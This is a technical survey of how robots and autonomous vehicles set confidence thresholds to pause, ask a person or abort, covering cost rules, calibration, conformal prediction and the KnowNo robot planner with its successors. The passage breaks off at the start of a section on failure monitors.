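# Choosing numeric confidence thresholds for robots and autonomous vehicles to pause, ask or abort

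## Confidence scores, thresholds and the cost of stopping

Robots and autonomous vehicles increasingly run on learned models, which engineers fit to data rather than program rule by rule. These models fail in ways their designers did not foresee, so many of the machines compute a confidence score, a number for how likely the next action or current task is to succeed. (A failure score is a number for how likely it is to fail.) The designer also picks a threshold, the score at which the machine changes what it does. The machine may pause, which means holding still for a time, send a confirmation request and wait for a person to answer, or abort, which means ending the task and moving to a safe state. Picking the threshold takes both statistics and a judgment about the downsides of each response, because a needless stop can do more harm than the failure it guards against.

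Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. OpenVLA, one of the models they tested in simulation, builds each movement from seven components, such as the rotation of the wrist and the opening of the gripper, and assigns a probability to the value it selects for each. Zollo and Zemel used the mean of those seven probabilities as the confidence score. For the instruction "put the wine bottle on the rack", they sketched a rule under which the robot stops when its gripper is touching or within a few inches of an object and the score is among the lowest 10% that the model produced at that stage of the task across all trials.

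In one episode (one attempt at the task from start to end), the score dropped sharply between 20% and 40% of the way through, and the arm later knocked the bottle down. Under the rule, the arm would have halted before it touched anything. In another, the score started below the threshold, but the arm was not yet near any object, so it could continue, and it racked the bottle. In a third, the rule would have stopped the arm needlessly, because the score fell below the threshold during a successful grasp. Zollo and Zemel offered this as a proof of concept. They built no proximity detector, and they worked out the stage of the task afterwards from the known length of each episode. The 10% is also unrelated to the price of the wine, the hazard of broken glass or how often the model fails. Scores would fall below the threshold a tenth of the time for a model that fails once in a thousand trials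 and for one that fails in half of them.

### What a stop costs

For an arm above a bench, a pause may do nothing worse than delay the task. The delay can even be worthwhile. Zollo and Zemel point out that a gripper hovering over a wine glass can collect more images before it commits to the grasp. On a road or beside a conveyor, however, the surroundings keep moving during the pause, so the machine faces a different situation when the pause ends. Asking for confirmation takes at least as much time and also requires the attention of a person, who may answer late or wrongly. Aborting forfeits the task and requires a safe state that the machine can reach from where it is.

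Stopping a robot halfway through a physical action can create risks of its own, as Gill-Lakhowal (2026) points out in *Physical AI Safety*, written for engineers who must decide what an industrial robot does when it loses permission to act. For example, an arm that freezes with a heavy part half out of a press has not returned to where it started. Gill-Lakhowal advises withdrawing permission at random points during tests and comparing what the robot does with an exit plan approved beforehand. The same test would suit a robot that stops on a low confidence score, since the mechanics of stopping do not depend on the reason for the command.

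Robots that balance are even harder to stop safely. Cutting the power usually makes a stationary arm safe, but a 150-pound humanoid falls over, and the fall may be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop, according to Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, put the average weight of current humanoids at 66 kg and warn that after a catastrophic failure one is likely to tumble or slump, trapping whatever is underneath, including pets, toddlers and elderly people. Other legged robots can fall too. Rainbow Robotics' manual page *Emergency stop procedures* cautions that the robot's legs do not lock when the power goes off, so it can still slide, roll or fall on slopes, stairs or slippery floors. In mid-2026, the safety requirements for self-balancing industrial robots from ISO, the international standards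 body, were still a committee draft.

A design needs both a confidence threshold and an action for it to trigger. The downsides of that action depend on the machine, the place and the moment.

### Selective prediction

Engineers studied the statistics of this choice in machines that read printed characters, long before robots used learned models. A reading machine could refuse a smudged letter and pass it to a clerk. Letting a model decline to answer or act on the cases where it is least sure is called selective prediction, and C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule for it in papers of 1957 and 1970. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, a refusal carries a penalty of t, and a right answer carries none. If the most probable reading of a letter has probability m, answering carries an average penalty of 1 − m, so the machine should refuse whenever 1 − m is greater than t. Hellman and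 Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, state the same threshold rule and note that the best threshold depends on the relative penalties for error and rejection.

Chow assumed that the designer knows the true probabilities, but a robot designer has only a score of uncertain quality and a sample of past cases. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) describe a trade-off between coverage and risk that applies here. Coverage is the share of cases on which the system acts without declining or asking. Risk is the average loss on those cases, which is the error rate if every error counts the same. Each threshold gives one pair of values, and moving the threshold from strict to loose traces the risk-coverage curve. El-Yaniv and Wiener also proved that, even for simple linear classifiers on noise-free data,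 some distributions force any learner that guarantees zero error to reject every case, so achieving very low risk may require rejecting a very large share of cases.

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes two ways to choose a point on the risk-coverage curve. A designer can fix the risk and maximize coverage, or fix the coverage and minimize risk. The wine-bottle threshold fixes coverage. Leaving aside the proximity condition, the robot continues in 90% of cases at each stage, whatever the failure rate among those cases. This approach suits an operator whose fixed number of helpers can answer only so many requests an hour. An operator who must meet a safety target has to fix the risk instead.

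Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, showed how to choose a confidence threshold with a guarantee on the error rate. Their method takes a trained model, a set of held-out cases with known outcomes, a target error rate, and a small tolerated probability δ that the guarantee is false. It sorts the cases by confidence and tries a threshold in the middle. It counts the errors among the cases above that threshold, then computes the highest true error rate still compatible with so few errors at the chosen level of certainty. If this upper bound is below the target, the method tries a lower threshold; otherwise it tries a higher one, halving the range each time. Testing many thresholds on the same data increases the chance that one meets the target by luck, so the method divides δ among the steps of the search.

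They tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, with a network that classified 93.5% of them correctly. They used about 5,000 photographs to set the threshold and another 5,000 to check it, with δ set to 0.001. The first three columns below give their results on the second set, and the last column is calculated from their figures by subtraction.

| Target error | Coverage | Error among accepted cases | Error among the cases added since the row above |
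|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% | |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.5% | 9% |
| 3% | 89.7% | 2.6% | 22% |
| 4% | 93.2% | 3.8% | 34% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.9% | 40% |
| 6% | 97.8% | 5.7% | 50% |

The error among accepted cases stayed under the target in every row, as intended. This average describes a fleet fairly well, but it is a poor guide to a case at the threshold, as the last column shows. When the target is relaxed from 1% to 2%, the network is wrong on about one in eleven of the additional photographs it accepts. At the loosest target in the table, it is wrong on half of the photographs added.

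High thresholds, by contrast, can make risk hard to estimate. Risk is the share of accepted cases that are errors, so when few cases are accepted, one error more or less changes the estimate considerably. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a study of abstention in scientific reasoning, reports risk at fixed coverage levels of 80% and 90%, where enough cases remain for a stable estimate.

### A threshold from costs

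Geifman and El-Yaniv preferred target error rates to Chow's costs because costs are often hard to state, and gave the example of setting the costs for disengaging an autopilot. This difficulty is real, but a target error rate does not remove it. Choosing the 2% row of the table also means accepting that the network will act on some cases it gets wrong 9% of the time. That choice implies a cost for errors, and it seems better to state the cost explicitly.

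Let p be the chance of failure if the robot acts on its own, and r the chance of failure after it has asked a person. Let a be the cost of asking, including the wait, and L the cost of a failure, in the same unit. Acting costs pL on average. Asking costs a for certain and leaves an expected loss of rL, because the person may be wrong or the robot may still fumble. Asking is the cheaper choice when pL > a + rL, and dividing by L gives the rule:

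**ask when p > r + a/L**

If the helper never errs, r is zero and this is Chow's rule with t = a/L.

If a failure costs 1,000, a request costs 5, and the chance of failure after asking is 1%, the threshold is 0.01 + 5/1,000 = 0.015, so the robot should ask when its confidence drops below 98.5%. If the helper is slow and a request costs 50, the threshold rises to 0.01 + 50/1,000 = 0.06, or 94% confidence. When the chance of failure is 3%, acting has an expected cost of 30, compared with 15 for asking the quick helper and 60 for asking the slow one. The robot should therefore ask if the helper is quick and act if the helper is slow, even though its confidence and the scene are the same. A careless helper also raises the threshold. If a request costs 5 but the chance of failure after asking is 5%, the threshold is 0.055.

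As L grows, a/L shrinks towards zero, so the threshold approaches r rather than zero. However severe the failure, a robot gains nothing by asking a person who is more likely than the robot to get the case wrong.

To include aborting in the same arithmetic, let b be the loss from aborting, counting both the lost task and any harm from the stop itself. The robot then chooses the smallest of pL, a + rL and b. If b is 100, asking the quick helper, at 15, is always better than aborting. When nobody is there to answer, the robot should abort only once p exceeds b/L, which is 0.10. A robot may therefore need one threshold for when it can reach a helper and another for when it can't. For a humanoid on a staircase, where aborting might mean a fall, b could be 600, and carrying on would then have a lower expected loss than aborting until p reaches 0.6.

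The rule makes three simplifications. It uses the same L for a scratched label and an injured bystander. It treats r as constant, although a scene that confuses the robot's cameras will probably confuse a person who sees it only through those cameras. It also treats a as fixed, although a lower threshold raises a by producing more requests and longer queues. A designer who cannot settle these quantities can still start from a threshold and work out what it implies about them. With r at 0.01, a threshold of 0.06 makes sense only if a failure is 20 times as bad as a request. A collision with a pedestrian is much worse than that, so the threshold would be wrong for that failure even if the exact value of L is unknown.

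### When the score is overconfident

The cost rule compares p with a number, so p has to be a real probability. A robot's confidence scores are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that it completes 90% of the episodes to which it gives 90% confidence. Many scores are not calibrated. The table below is an invented example of a robot that understates its chance of failure by a factor of four. It uses the quick helper's costs, with a threshold of 1.5%.

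| Stated chance of failure | Actual frequency of failure | Decision at the 1.5% threshold | Average cost of that decision | Cost of the best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.8% | act | 8 | 8 (act) |
| 0.5% | 2% | act | 20 | 15 (ask) |
| 1% | 4% | act | 40 | 15 (ask) |
| 3% | 12% | ask | 15 | 15 (ask) |

The extra cost comes from the middle rows, where the stated figure is below the threshold and the true one is above it. If the four kinds of episode are equally common, the robot's decisions cost 20.75 on average, compared with 13.25 for the best decisions and 15 for asking every time without a score. An overconfident score can therefore be worse than no score, even when the threshold is derived correctly.

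Robot policies can be overconfident partly because a vision-language-action (VLA) model assigns probabilities to its next movement, while the designer wants to know whether the whole episode will succeed. Zollo and Zemel compared scores with outcomes over time in simulated tasks, with 500 trials for each suite of tasks. With OpenVLA, the agreement between score and outcome improved sharply until about halfway through the task, as the robot gathered more views of the scene, then levelled off or got worse. Late in a failed episode, for example, a bottle may already have tipped over, making success impossible, while the model still assigns a high probability to its next movement. Averaging all the scores since the start separated failures from successes better but did not fix the overconfidence. Near the end of the task, even the group of trials with the lowest average scores had high confidence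 and almost no successes.

The usual remedy is to recalibrate the score by collecting trials with known outcomes and fitting a curve that converts the stated score into the observed frequency. In the invented table, this means multiplying the score by four. Dividing the threshold by four instead, to 0.375%, would lead to the same decisions. When the error is less regular, no single threshold is enough. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a 2000 study of satellite and airborne image classification, shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Varying the wine-bottle threshold with the stage of the task is a similar idea.

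Even a perfectly calibrated score can be useless for deciding when a robot should ask. A robot that succeeds in 96% of its episodes and reports 96% every time is perfectly calibrated, but its score does not separate likely successes from likely failures. The decision to ask depends on how the score ranks cases. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measured how far real scores fall short of a perfect order, in which every case the model gets right ranks above every case it gets wrong. For a model that is right 90% of the time, a perfect order would give 100% accuracy at any coverage (the share of cases accepted) up to 90%. They proved that the shortfall is no greater than the sum of several terms, including noise in the data, the model's limited capacity, faulty ranking and the finite size of the sample. Recalibration that preserves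 the order of the scores does not reduce the ranking term, because the system accepts the same cases as before at any given coverage.

Rabanser and Papernot's experiments agree with the proof. On CIFAR-100, a hundred-category version of the photograph collection, temperature scaling (a standard one-parameter recalibration) brought stated confidence much closer to observed accuracy but barely changed the shortfall. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the shortfall most, because the average ranks the cases differently. The shortfall grew under distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system was trained on and those it now operates in. This happened with artificially corrupted photographs and with cancer slides from a hospital system not represented in the training data. Unlike the scores of these image classifiers, a robot's score changes from moment to moment,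 but the argument about order still applies because it is purely logical.

Two of the remedies that Zollo and Zemel tried on VLAs can change the order of the confidence scores. One averages the score over 20 rewordings of the instruction, which cut the average gap between confidence and success by up to roughly 40% for OpenVLA. The other recalibrates each component of the movement separately before averaging. They reasoned that a model is unlikely to be equally overconfident about a gripper command that occurs in nearly every demonstration and a rare twist of the wrist.

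### Thresholds from a calibration set

Conformal prediction doesn't require calibrated probabilities. It sets a threshold using a calibration set, a collection of held-out cases with known outcomes, so that an error rate stays within a bound. The most common version, split conformal prediction, keeps the calibration cases separate from the training data and works as follows.

1. Choose a score that is larger the worse a candidate answer fits a case. One minus the model's probability for that answer will do.
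2. Compute the score of the correct answer for each of the n calibration cases.
3. Choose a tolerated error rate α, multiply n + 1 by 1 − α, and round up to a whole number k.
4. Sort the n scores from low to high and take the k-th as the threshold.
5. For a new case, keep every candidate answer whose score does not exceed the threshold.

The remaining answers then include the correct one with probability at least 1 − α. With 200 calibration cases and α at 5%, k is 201 × 0.95 = 190.95, rounded up to 191, so the threshold is the 191st lowest score. A robot planner can act when one answer remains and ask a person when several do. A designer can apply the same steps to the failure scores of successful episodes and raise an alarm above the threshold, which keeps the share of successful episodes that trigger a false alarm at or below α. This does not guarantee that the alarm catches any minimum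 number of failures.

The proof starts by ranking the new case's score together with the n old ones. If nothing distinguishes the new case from the old, its score is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks. The chance that it is among the lowest k is therefore k/(n + 1), which step 3 made at least 1 − α. Ties can only raise this chance. The proof doesn't depend on the model's quality, but a poor model produces large sets of answers and constant requests for help. The designer also needs enough calibration cases, at least 99 for α = 1%, because with fewer, k exceeds n and no finite threshold qualifies.

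The guarantee depends on the condition "if nothing distinguishes the new case from the old". This condition is called exchangeability, and it means that shuffling the calibration cases and the new case together would not change their statistics. It is weaker than independence but still a strong assumption for a robot. Successive camera frames from one episode resemble each other far more than frames from different episodes, so the designer should count episodes, not frames. Moving the robot to a new kitchen or changing its gripper breaks the assumption, and some methods handle such cases by updating the threshold as outcomes come in. Even where exchangeability holds, the guarantee is an average over all cases and all calibration sets the designer might have drawn. A robot with a 5% error rate overall could be failing on 30% of glass objects if glass is rare.

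The guarantee also does not cover the error rate among the cases where the robot goes ahead, which is what most operators care about. Raising the threshold does not always lower this rate. If ten cases pass and the only wrong one has the second-highest confidence, the error rate is 10%, and a stricter threshold that leaves only the top two raises it to 50%. The standard proofs for this kind of risk control require a loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold rises. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends them to other losses, provided the procedure for choosing the threshold is stable, meaning roughly that changing one calibration case makes little difference to the result. For selective prediction, the procedure it analyses picks the smallest threshold that keeps the risk under control.

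### Rare failures and small samples

Even a good score with a sound threshold runs into arithmetic when failures are rare. Two rates describe an alarm. The detection rate D is the share of failing episodes on which it goes off, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of episodes that would have succeeded on which it goes off anyway. The person who answers it wants to know something else, the probability that this alarm is a true one, or positive predictive value. If failures occur in a share f of episodes, it is

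**fD / (fD + (1 − f)F)**

Suppose failures occur in 1% of episodes, and an alarm detects 90% of them but also goes off in 5% of episodes without a failure. In 10,000 episodes, it would catch 90 of the 100 failures and give 495 false alarms in the other 9,900 episodes. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, would be true. Catching every failure would raise that share only to 17%. For half of the alarms to be true at 90% detection, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.9%.

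Such an alarm is still useful. When it sounds, the chance of failure is 15%, which is above the cost rule's threshold of 1.5% with the quick helper and 6% with the slow one. When it is silent, the chance is about 0.1%, below both thresholds. The robot should therefore ask at every alarm and act otherwise, even though 85% of its requests will be needless. This calculation assumes that r stays at 1%, meaning that the helper examines the 585th request as carefully as the first.

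The other limit is the amount of evidence. Suppose a team fixes a threshold, runs 300 trials in which the robot goes ahead without asking, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were b, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − b) to the power of 300. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives b = 0.99%, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the bound after a run with no failures is 3 divided by the number of trials. A single failure in the 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%. Geifman and El-Yaniv's search for a threshold computes its upper bound with the general form of the same equation, which allows for errors.

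The threshold must be fixed before the trials. A team that tries ten thresholds on the same 300 trials and keeps one that shows no failures has had ten chances to get that result by luck. A simple correction, dividing the 5% chance of error by ten, puts the upper bound on the failure rate at about 1.75%, even if all 300 trials pass at the chosen threshold. Trials in which the robot asked for help do not count, so a robot that acts alone in 78% of episodes needs about 385 episodes to get 300 that count. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 unaided trials without a failure, all at the same threshold and in conditions like those the robot will work in.

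## A language-model planner that asks for help

An instruction to a household robot often fits more than one action. If a robot is told to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter, it can pick one or ask which bowl the person means. Picking the metal one could start a fire. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a system for deciding whether to ask. It was the first to apply conformal prediction to a language-model robot planner, and later researchers have both built on it and compared their own methods against it.

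In KnowNo, an object detector lists in text what is on the counter. Using this list and a few examples from other scenes, a language model writes four different next steps. KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", shuffles the five, labels them A to E and asks the model which is correct. The model's probabilities for the five letters serve as confidence scores. If exactly one option reaches a cut-off, the robot carries it out. If several do, the robot presents them to a person, who picks one or halts the robot if none is right.

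The letters keep a sentence's length from affecting its score. A language model computes the probability of a sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its parts, so a long sentence scores lower than a short one with the same meaning. When Ren and colleagues used the probabilities of whole sentences instead of letters, a simulated robot asked for help in every task with a vague quantity such as "a few blocks", compared with 79% of those tasks when they used letters.

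### Computing the cut-off

Suppose a designer has 99 calibration cases, each with the correct option marked, and tolerates errors in 15% of tasks. For each case, the designer computes one minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct option. Under the conformal recipe, the designer then takes the 85th smallest value, because (99 + 1) × 0.85 = 85. If that value is 0.93, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.93 = 0.07.

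The robot rules out any option whose confidence is below the 7% cut-off. The robot can act only after ruling out four of the five options, so the remaining option must have more than 72%. The probabilities below are invented.

| Probabilities of the five options | Options kept | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.02, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 1 | act |
| 0.80, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 1 | act |
| 0.80, 0.17, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2 | ask |
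| 0.50, 0.44, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 | 2 | ask |

The leading option has 80% in both middle rows, but the robot asks only in the one where a single rival has 17%. Raising the cut-off to 50% would make the robot act without asking in all four rows, including the last, where the choice is nearly a coin toss.

The cut-off is low because the model sometimes gave the correct option very little probability during calibration. This can happen when the model is confidently wrong, or when the instruction has several sensible readings and the person means an unlikely one. A model that gave correct options more probability would produce a higher cut-off, so the robot would act alone more often.

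If the correct option is among those kept, the robot either carries it out or shows it to a person who will choose it, so the 85% guarantee for the list of options is also an 85% guarantee for the plan. But this guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, and an unlucky draw of 99 cases can give a cut-off that keeps the correct option less than 80% of the time. Ren and colleagues use a stricter version that holds with 99% probability for the calibration set the designer actually has. With 99 cases, this means taking the 93rd value instead of the 85th, which lowers the cut-off and makes the robot ask for help more often. The correction shrinks with more data. With the 400 cases that Ren and colleagues used, the designer aims for an error rate of about 11% to be 99% sure that the actual rate is at most 15%. Labelling those cases took about an hour and a half for tasks with one decision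 and four hours for longer tasks.

### Tasks with several steps

Sorting three objects takes three decisions. If each were independently right 85% of the time, all three would be right only 61% of the time. The decisions are not independent, though, because what the robot finds at the second step depends on what it did at the first.

KnowNo deals with both problems by treating a whole task as one calibration case. The designer takes the correct action at every step, notes the probability the model gave it, and keeps only the lowest value for the task. A task with probabilities of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.12 is recorded as 0.12. The designer then uses the recipe to turn these lowest values into a single cut-off, which the robot applies at every step. In at least 85% of new tasks, the lowest value reaches the cut-off, so the others do too and the correct option remains available throughout.

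The proof doesn't need to cover the scenes a robot reaches after making a mistake, which the calibration tasks never contained. As long as the correct option is on the list, the robot takes the correct action, alone or with help, and stays on the path that calibration followed. Its first departure from that path already counts as a failure. The method's drawback is that the hardest step of each task determines the cut-off, and the robot then applies the same caution to the easy steps.

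*ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) extended the idea to tasks of varying length, using navigation models that follow written directions through photographed buildings. It first showed that treating every step as a separate calibration case can miss the target. With a target of 90%, one model's lists contained the correct move at only 85% of steps in new buildings. With a target of 70%, each list had shrunk to the model's top-ranked move, which was correct at 61% of steps.

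Their own method adjusts each step's score for the model's confidence and, like KnowNo, calibrates on the worst step of each route. When they drew calibration and test routes at random from the same pool, the share of routes covered from start to finish was within 0.2 percentage points of the target. In buildings absent from the models' training data, that share fell below the target for five of the six combinations of model and data.

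### Success and help rates

Ren and colleagues first tested KnowNo on a simulated arm with three blocks and three bowls, using Google's PaLM-2L language model. The instructions were vague about an object's name ("receptacle" for a bowl), the number ("a few blocks") or the position ("next to the green bowl", when the person had one side in mind). They ran 200 trials of each method on each kind of vagueness, with a target of 85%, and KnowNo came closest to the target overall. It asked for help in 18% of tasks with vague names, 79% with vague numbers and 69% with vague positions.

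The most informative comparison is between KnowNo and a hand-set threshold that Ren and colleagues call Simple Set. Simple Set adds options to the list, most probable first, until their combined probability exceeds the target. This method needs calibrated probabilities, which the model did not provide, and it missed the target. At some levels of success, KnowNo needed as much as 24% less help than Simple Set. Having the model name the plausible options itself gave the designer no way to choose an error rate, and it succeeded in only 35% of tasks with vague positions.

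Two tests on real robots followed. In one, an arm sorted three toy food items by a person's tastes, only some of which the planner knew. In the other, a mobile robot ran errands in an office kitchen, such as throwing away a drink or putting a bowl in the microwave. The table gives the results by method.

| Task and target | Method | Plan correct | Task completed | Decisions with a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
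| Sorting food, 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| | Simple Set, retuned | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| | Never ask | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen errands, 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| | Simple Set, retuned | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | Never ask | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Ren and colleagues had to retune Simple Set to compare it fairly with KnowNo. At the nominal 75% setting in the sorting task, Simple Set asked for help at 87% of steps, so they used simulation to find the setting, 58%, that gave the same plan success as KnowNo. A hand-set threshold can therefore reach the desired success rate, but only after someone has adjusted it against known outcomes. That takes the same kind of data as calibration, and in these tests the retuned Simple Set still asked for help more often than KnowNo.

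Even with KnowNo, the sorting robot still asked for help at least once in 92% of its 50 trials. Some of these requests were unavoidable, because no planner can infer a stranger's food preferences, such as whether they like peaches.

In the kitchen, the plan was right in 87% of tasks, but the robot completed only 76%. Its movement skills worked about 86% of the time, and 0.87 × 0.86 is about 0.75. The plan met the 85% guarantee, but the completion rate fell short of it. If the skills stayed at 86%, the plan would have to be right 99% of the time for the robot to complete 85% of its tasks.

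The choice of language model affected the number of requests for help more than the success rate. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, favoured the letters D and E over A and B, whatever options they labelled. In kitchen tasks run without a physical robot, its plans still succeeded 87% of the time, but it needed help in 86% of the tasks.

### Lucky guesses and needless questions

One of the kitchen trials shows a weakness in these measures. A person told the robot to put the soda in the drawer, but there were a Coke and a Sprite on the counter and two drawers below it. KnowNo kept only one option, putting the Coke in the top drawer, which happened to be what the person wanted. Ren and colleagues attribute the choice of drawer to the model's bias towards top drawers. The trial counts as a success without help, the best possible result, even though the robot should have asked.

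*Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac, 2024) tested KnowNo with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on 200 kitchen tasks that included safety hazards, counting needless questions and confident mistakes separately. KnowNo succeeded in 84.5% of the tasks, just under its 85% target. But it asked for help in 51% of the tasks with unambiguous instructions, and when it acted without asking, it was wrong 35% of the time.

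Both figures are compatible with the guarantee. The robot acted alone in 22.5% of tasks and was wrong in 35% of those, which is about 8% of all tasks and within the 15% allowance. But an operator who assumes the robot knows what it is doing whenever it does not ask would be badly misled. The questions were often poor too. In about half of the tasks, the list of options included something that did not fit the instruction. For example, a robot asked to fetch a soda might offer Coke, Sprite or an apple.

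Liang and colleagues improved the planner's confidence scores before calibrating them. Their planner looks up three similar tasks from a collection of 400, each with an explanation of which options were valid and why, and then writes its own explanation before it assigns probabilities. With the same conformal calibration and target, it asked needless questions on 6% of unambiguous tasks, down from 51%, and its mistakes when acting alone fell from 35% to 22%.

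Their planner did even better when it skipped the conformal step and just named the valid options. It succeeded in 96.5% of tasks, asked no needless questions and was wrong in 4% of the cases where it acted alone. With this direct method, a designer can't set an error rate in advance and has to measure it by testing, but a designer who can run such a test may reasonably prefer the direct method.

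Stronger language models also lead to fewer needless questions. On a separate set of 200 unambiguous instructions, KnowNo asked for help in 67% of tasks with GPT-3.5 and 36.5% with GPT-4 Turbo. Both models are now old, and KnowNo would probably ask less often with current ones.

### What the guarantee assumes

KnowNo's guarantee holds only if the person answers correctly, which Ren and colleagues assumed in their experiments. If the person got one answer in twenty wrong, the success rate of a robot that asks in 67% of tasks would fall by about three percentage points, and it would fall further for a robot that asks more often.

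The correct action must also be among the options. If it isn't, a person can supply it, provided the model gives enough probability to the fifth option, "an option not listed here". This doesn't help when the description of the scene is wrong. If the detector misses the metal bowl, the description lists only one bowl and the instruction appears unambiguous. Ren and colleagues avoided putting some dark toys, such as the peanut butter and the meat patty, in the same scene because their detector confused them.

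The opposite problem is a list that includes options it shouldn't. Language models sometimes propose actions on objects that aren't in the scene, especially when the instruction mentions such an object. Mullen and Manocha (2024), in *LAP, Using Action Feasibility for Improved Uncertainty Alignment*, multiply each option's probability by a feasibility score. One version of the score is zero if the option mentions a missing object. Another is the probability that the language model answers "True" when asked whether the action is possible and safe, which can eliminate the option of putting the metal bowl in the microwave. In their real-world tests, this reduced requests for help by more than a third at a success rate of 70%. They compared methods over a range of thresholds instead of calibrating one, so the improvement is in how well the score ranks the options.

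Finally, new tasks must resemble the calibration tasks. Ren and colleagues generated both from the same templates, so the assumption held by construction. Nothing guarantees this in a real household, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) adds that exchangeability is less plausible when decisions are sequential. Liang and colleagues tested KnowNo on 100 tasks with new objects and instructions, keeping the old calibration. It succeeded on 85% of them with GPT-4 Turbo, which matched the target, and on 80% with GPT-3.5. With 100 tasks, a five-point shortfall could be chance, so this is weak evidence of a problem.

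*AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, with 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions that differ only in whether they are ambiguous. Its scenes have at least a dozen objects, plus fixtures such as an oven and a sink, while KnowNo's own tasks have three or four objects. The robot should ask which mug to use for coffee when a glass one and a ceramic one are available, but it should not ask whether to wash the vegetables for a salad. KnowNo and two other conformal methods had difficulty with these tasks. Ivanova and colleagues conclude that the probabilities language models give to their answers are probably an inadequate measure of uncertainty. Recalibrating the cut-off on such tasks would restore the guarantee, but if the score measures uncertainty poorly, the robot would have to ask many unnecessary questions.

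### Ambiguous instructions and incapable robots

KnowNo also assumes that the robot can carry out whatever the person chooses. If a person says which of two holes a block should go into, but the arm has never learned to reach that hole, the task will still fail. In the cost rule, r (the chance of failure after asking) is small when the instruction is ambiguous and close to one when the robot lacks the skill, so asking is worthwhile only in the first case. A single confidence score can be equally low in both cases, so it may not show whether asking would help.

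*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a system that distinguishes the two. The learned policy that moves the arm proposes ten movements. A world model, a network trained to predict future camera images, simulates each movement, and a vision-language model describes each outcome in words. A second vision-language model compares the distinct outcomes with the instruction and assigns a probability to each one and to a final option, "none of the above". Every option except the last is the predicted result of a movement that the arm is ready to make, whereas KnowNo's planner writes its options without regard to the arm's skill.

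Yuan and colleagues illustrate the system with an arm whose proposed movements lead to the two holes at the back of a board.

| Predicted outcome | "Back left corner" | "My dominant-hand side" | "Front left hole" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm fails to insert the block | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Block in back left hole | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| Block in back right hole | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| None of the above | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.87 |

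With a cut-off of 0.2, for example, one movement remains for the back left corner, and the arm makes it. Two remain for the dominant-hand side, so the robot asks whether the person wants left or right. For the front left hole, only "none of the above" remains. The robot is highly confident that it can't do this task, so it asks the person to take over the controls and correct its movement, and it later trains on these corrections.

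When several actions are acceptable, Yuan and colleagues' calibration requires all of them to stay on the list, whereas KnowNo's requires only one. This stricter requirement discourages guesses like the one about the top drawer.

They also changed how the model arrives at its probabilities. If all ten movements lead to the right-hand hole, a vision-language model tends to choose that hole without accounting for the possibility that the person is left-handed. Their system first lists what the person might mean, with a probability for each meaning, then judges the options under each meaning and takes the weighted average. If there is a 10% probability that the person is left-handed, "none of the above" gets about 10%, because no proposed movement would suit a left-hander.

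The researchers calibrated on 80 pairs of scenes and instructions with a target of 85%. They tested a real arm on 20 clear and 20 ambiguous instructions per task. In one task, the arm put a cup into one of two bins. The success rates were as follows.

| Method | Clear instructions | Ambiguous instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 35% | 35% |
| Model picks a movement, uncalibrated | 80% | 50% |
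| Calibrated, with questions | 85% | 65% |
| Calibrated, with questions, after training on corrections | 90% | 80% |

Most of the gain on clear instructions came from choosing among ten movements, which needs no threshold. Asking questions helped more with ambiguous instructions, but the increase from 50% to 65% was only three more successes in 20 trials. On the harder task of inserting a block, the final rates were 75% and 70%, both below the target. Yuan and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the world model's trouble predicting precise contact.

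The system also needed less human help than two established ways of collecting corrections. In the cup task, people intervened during 6% of the robot's steps on average, compared with 10% when a person watched and took over at will, and 16% when disagreement among several copies of the policy triggered the request. These figures count a spoken question as one step of intervention, which is fair if the person is already standing beside the robot but understates the effort if they have to walk in from another room to answer.

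The guarantee still depends on assumptions about the arm. KnowNo assumes that the arm can do what the planner chooses, while Yuan and colleagues assume that the world model correctly predicts what the arm will do and that the descriptions are accurate. If the world model shows a block sliding into a hole that the real arm will miss, the calibrated list contains a failure labelled as a success. After training on corrections, the improved policy also proposes different movements from those in the calibration set, so Yuan and colleagues collect newly labelled cases and recalibrate after each round of training.

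## Failure alarms for robot arms run by learned policies

With KnowNo, the robot asks its questions before it acts. Even if the plan is right, a moving arm can still miss a grasp, drop the object or freeze. While the policy (the learned model that turns camera images into movements) runs, a failure monitor computes a failure score a few times a second and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

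### What the score measures

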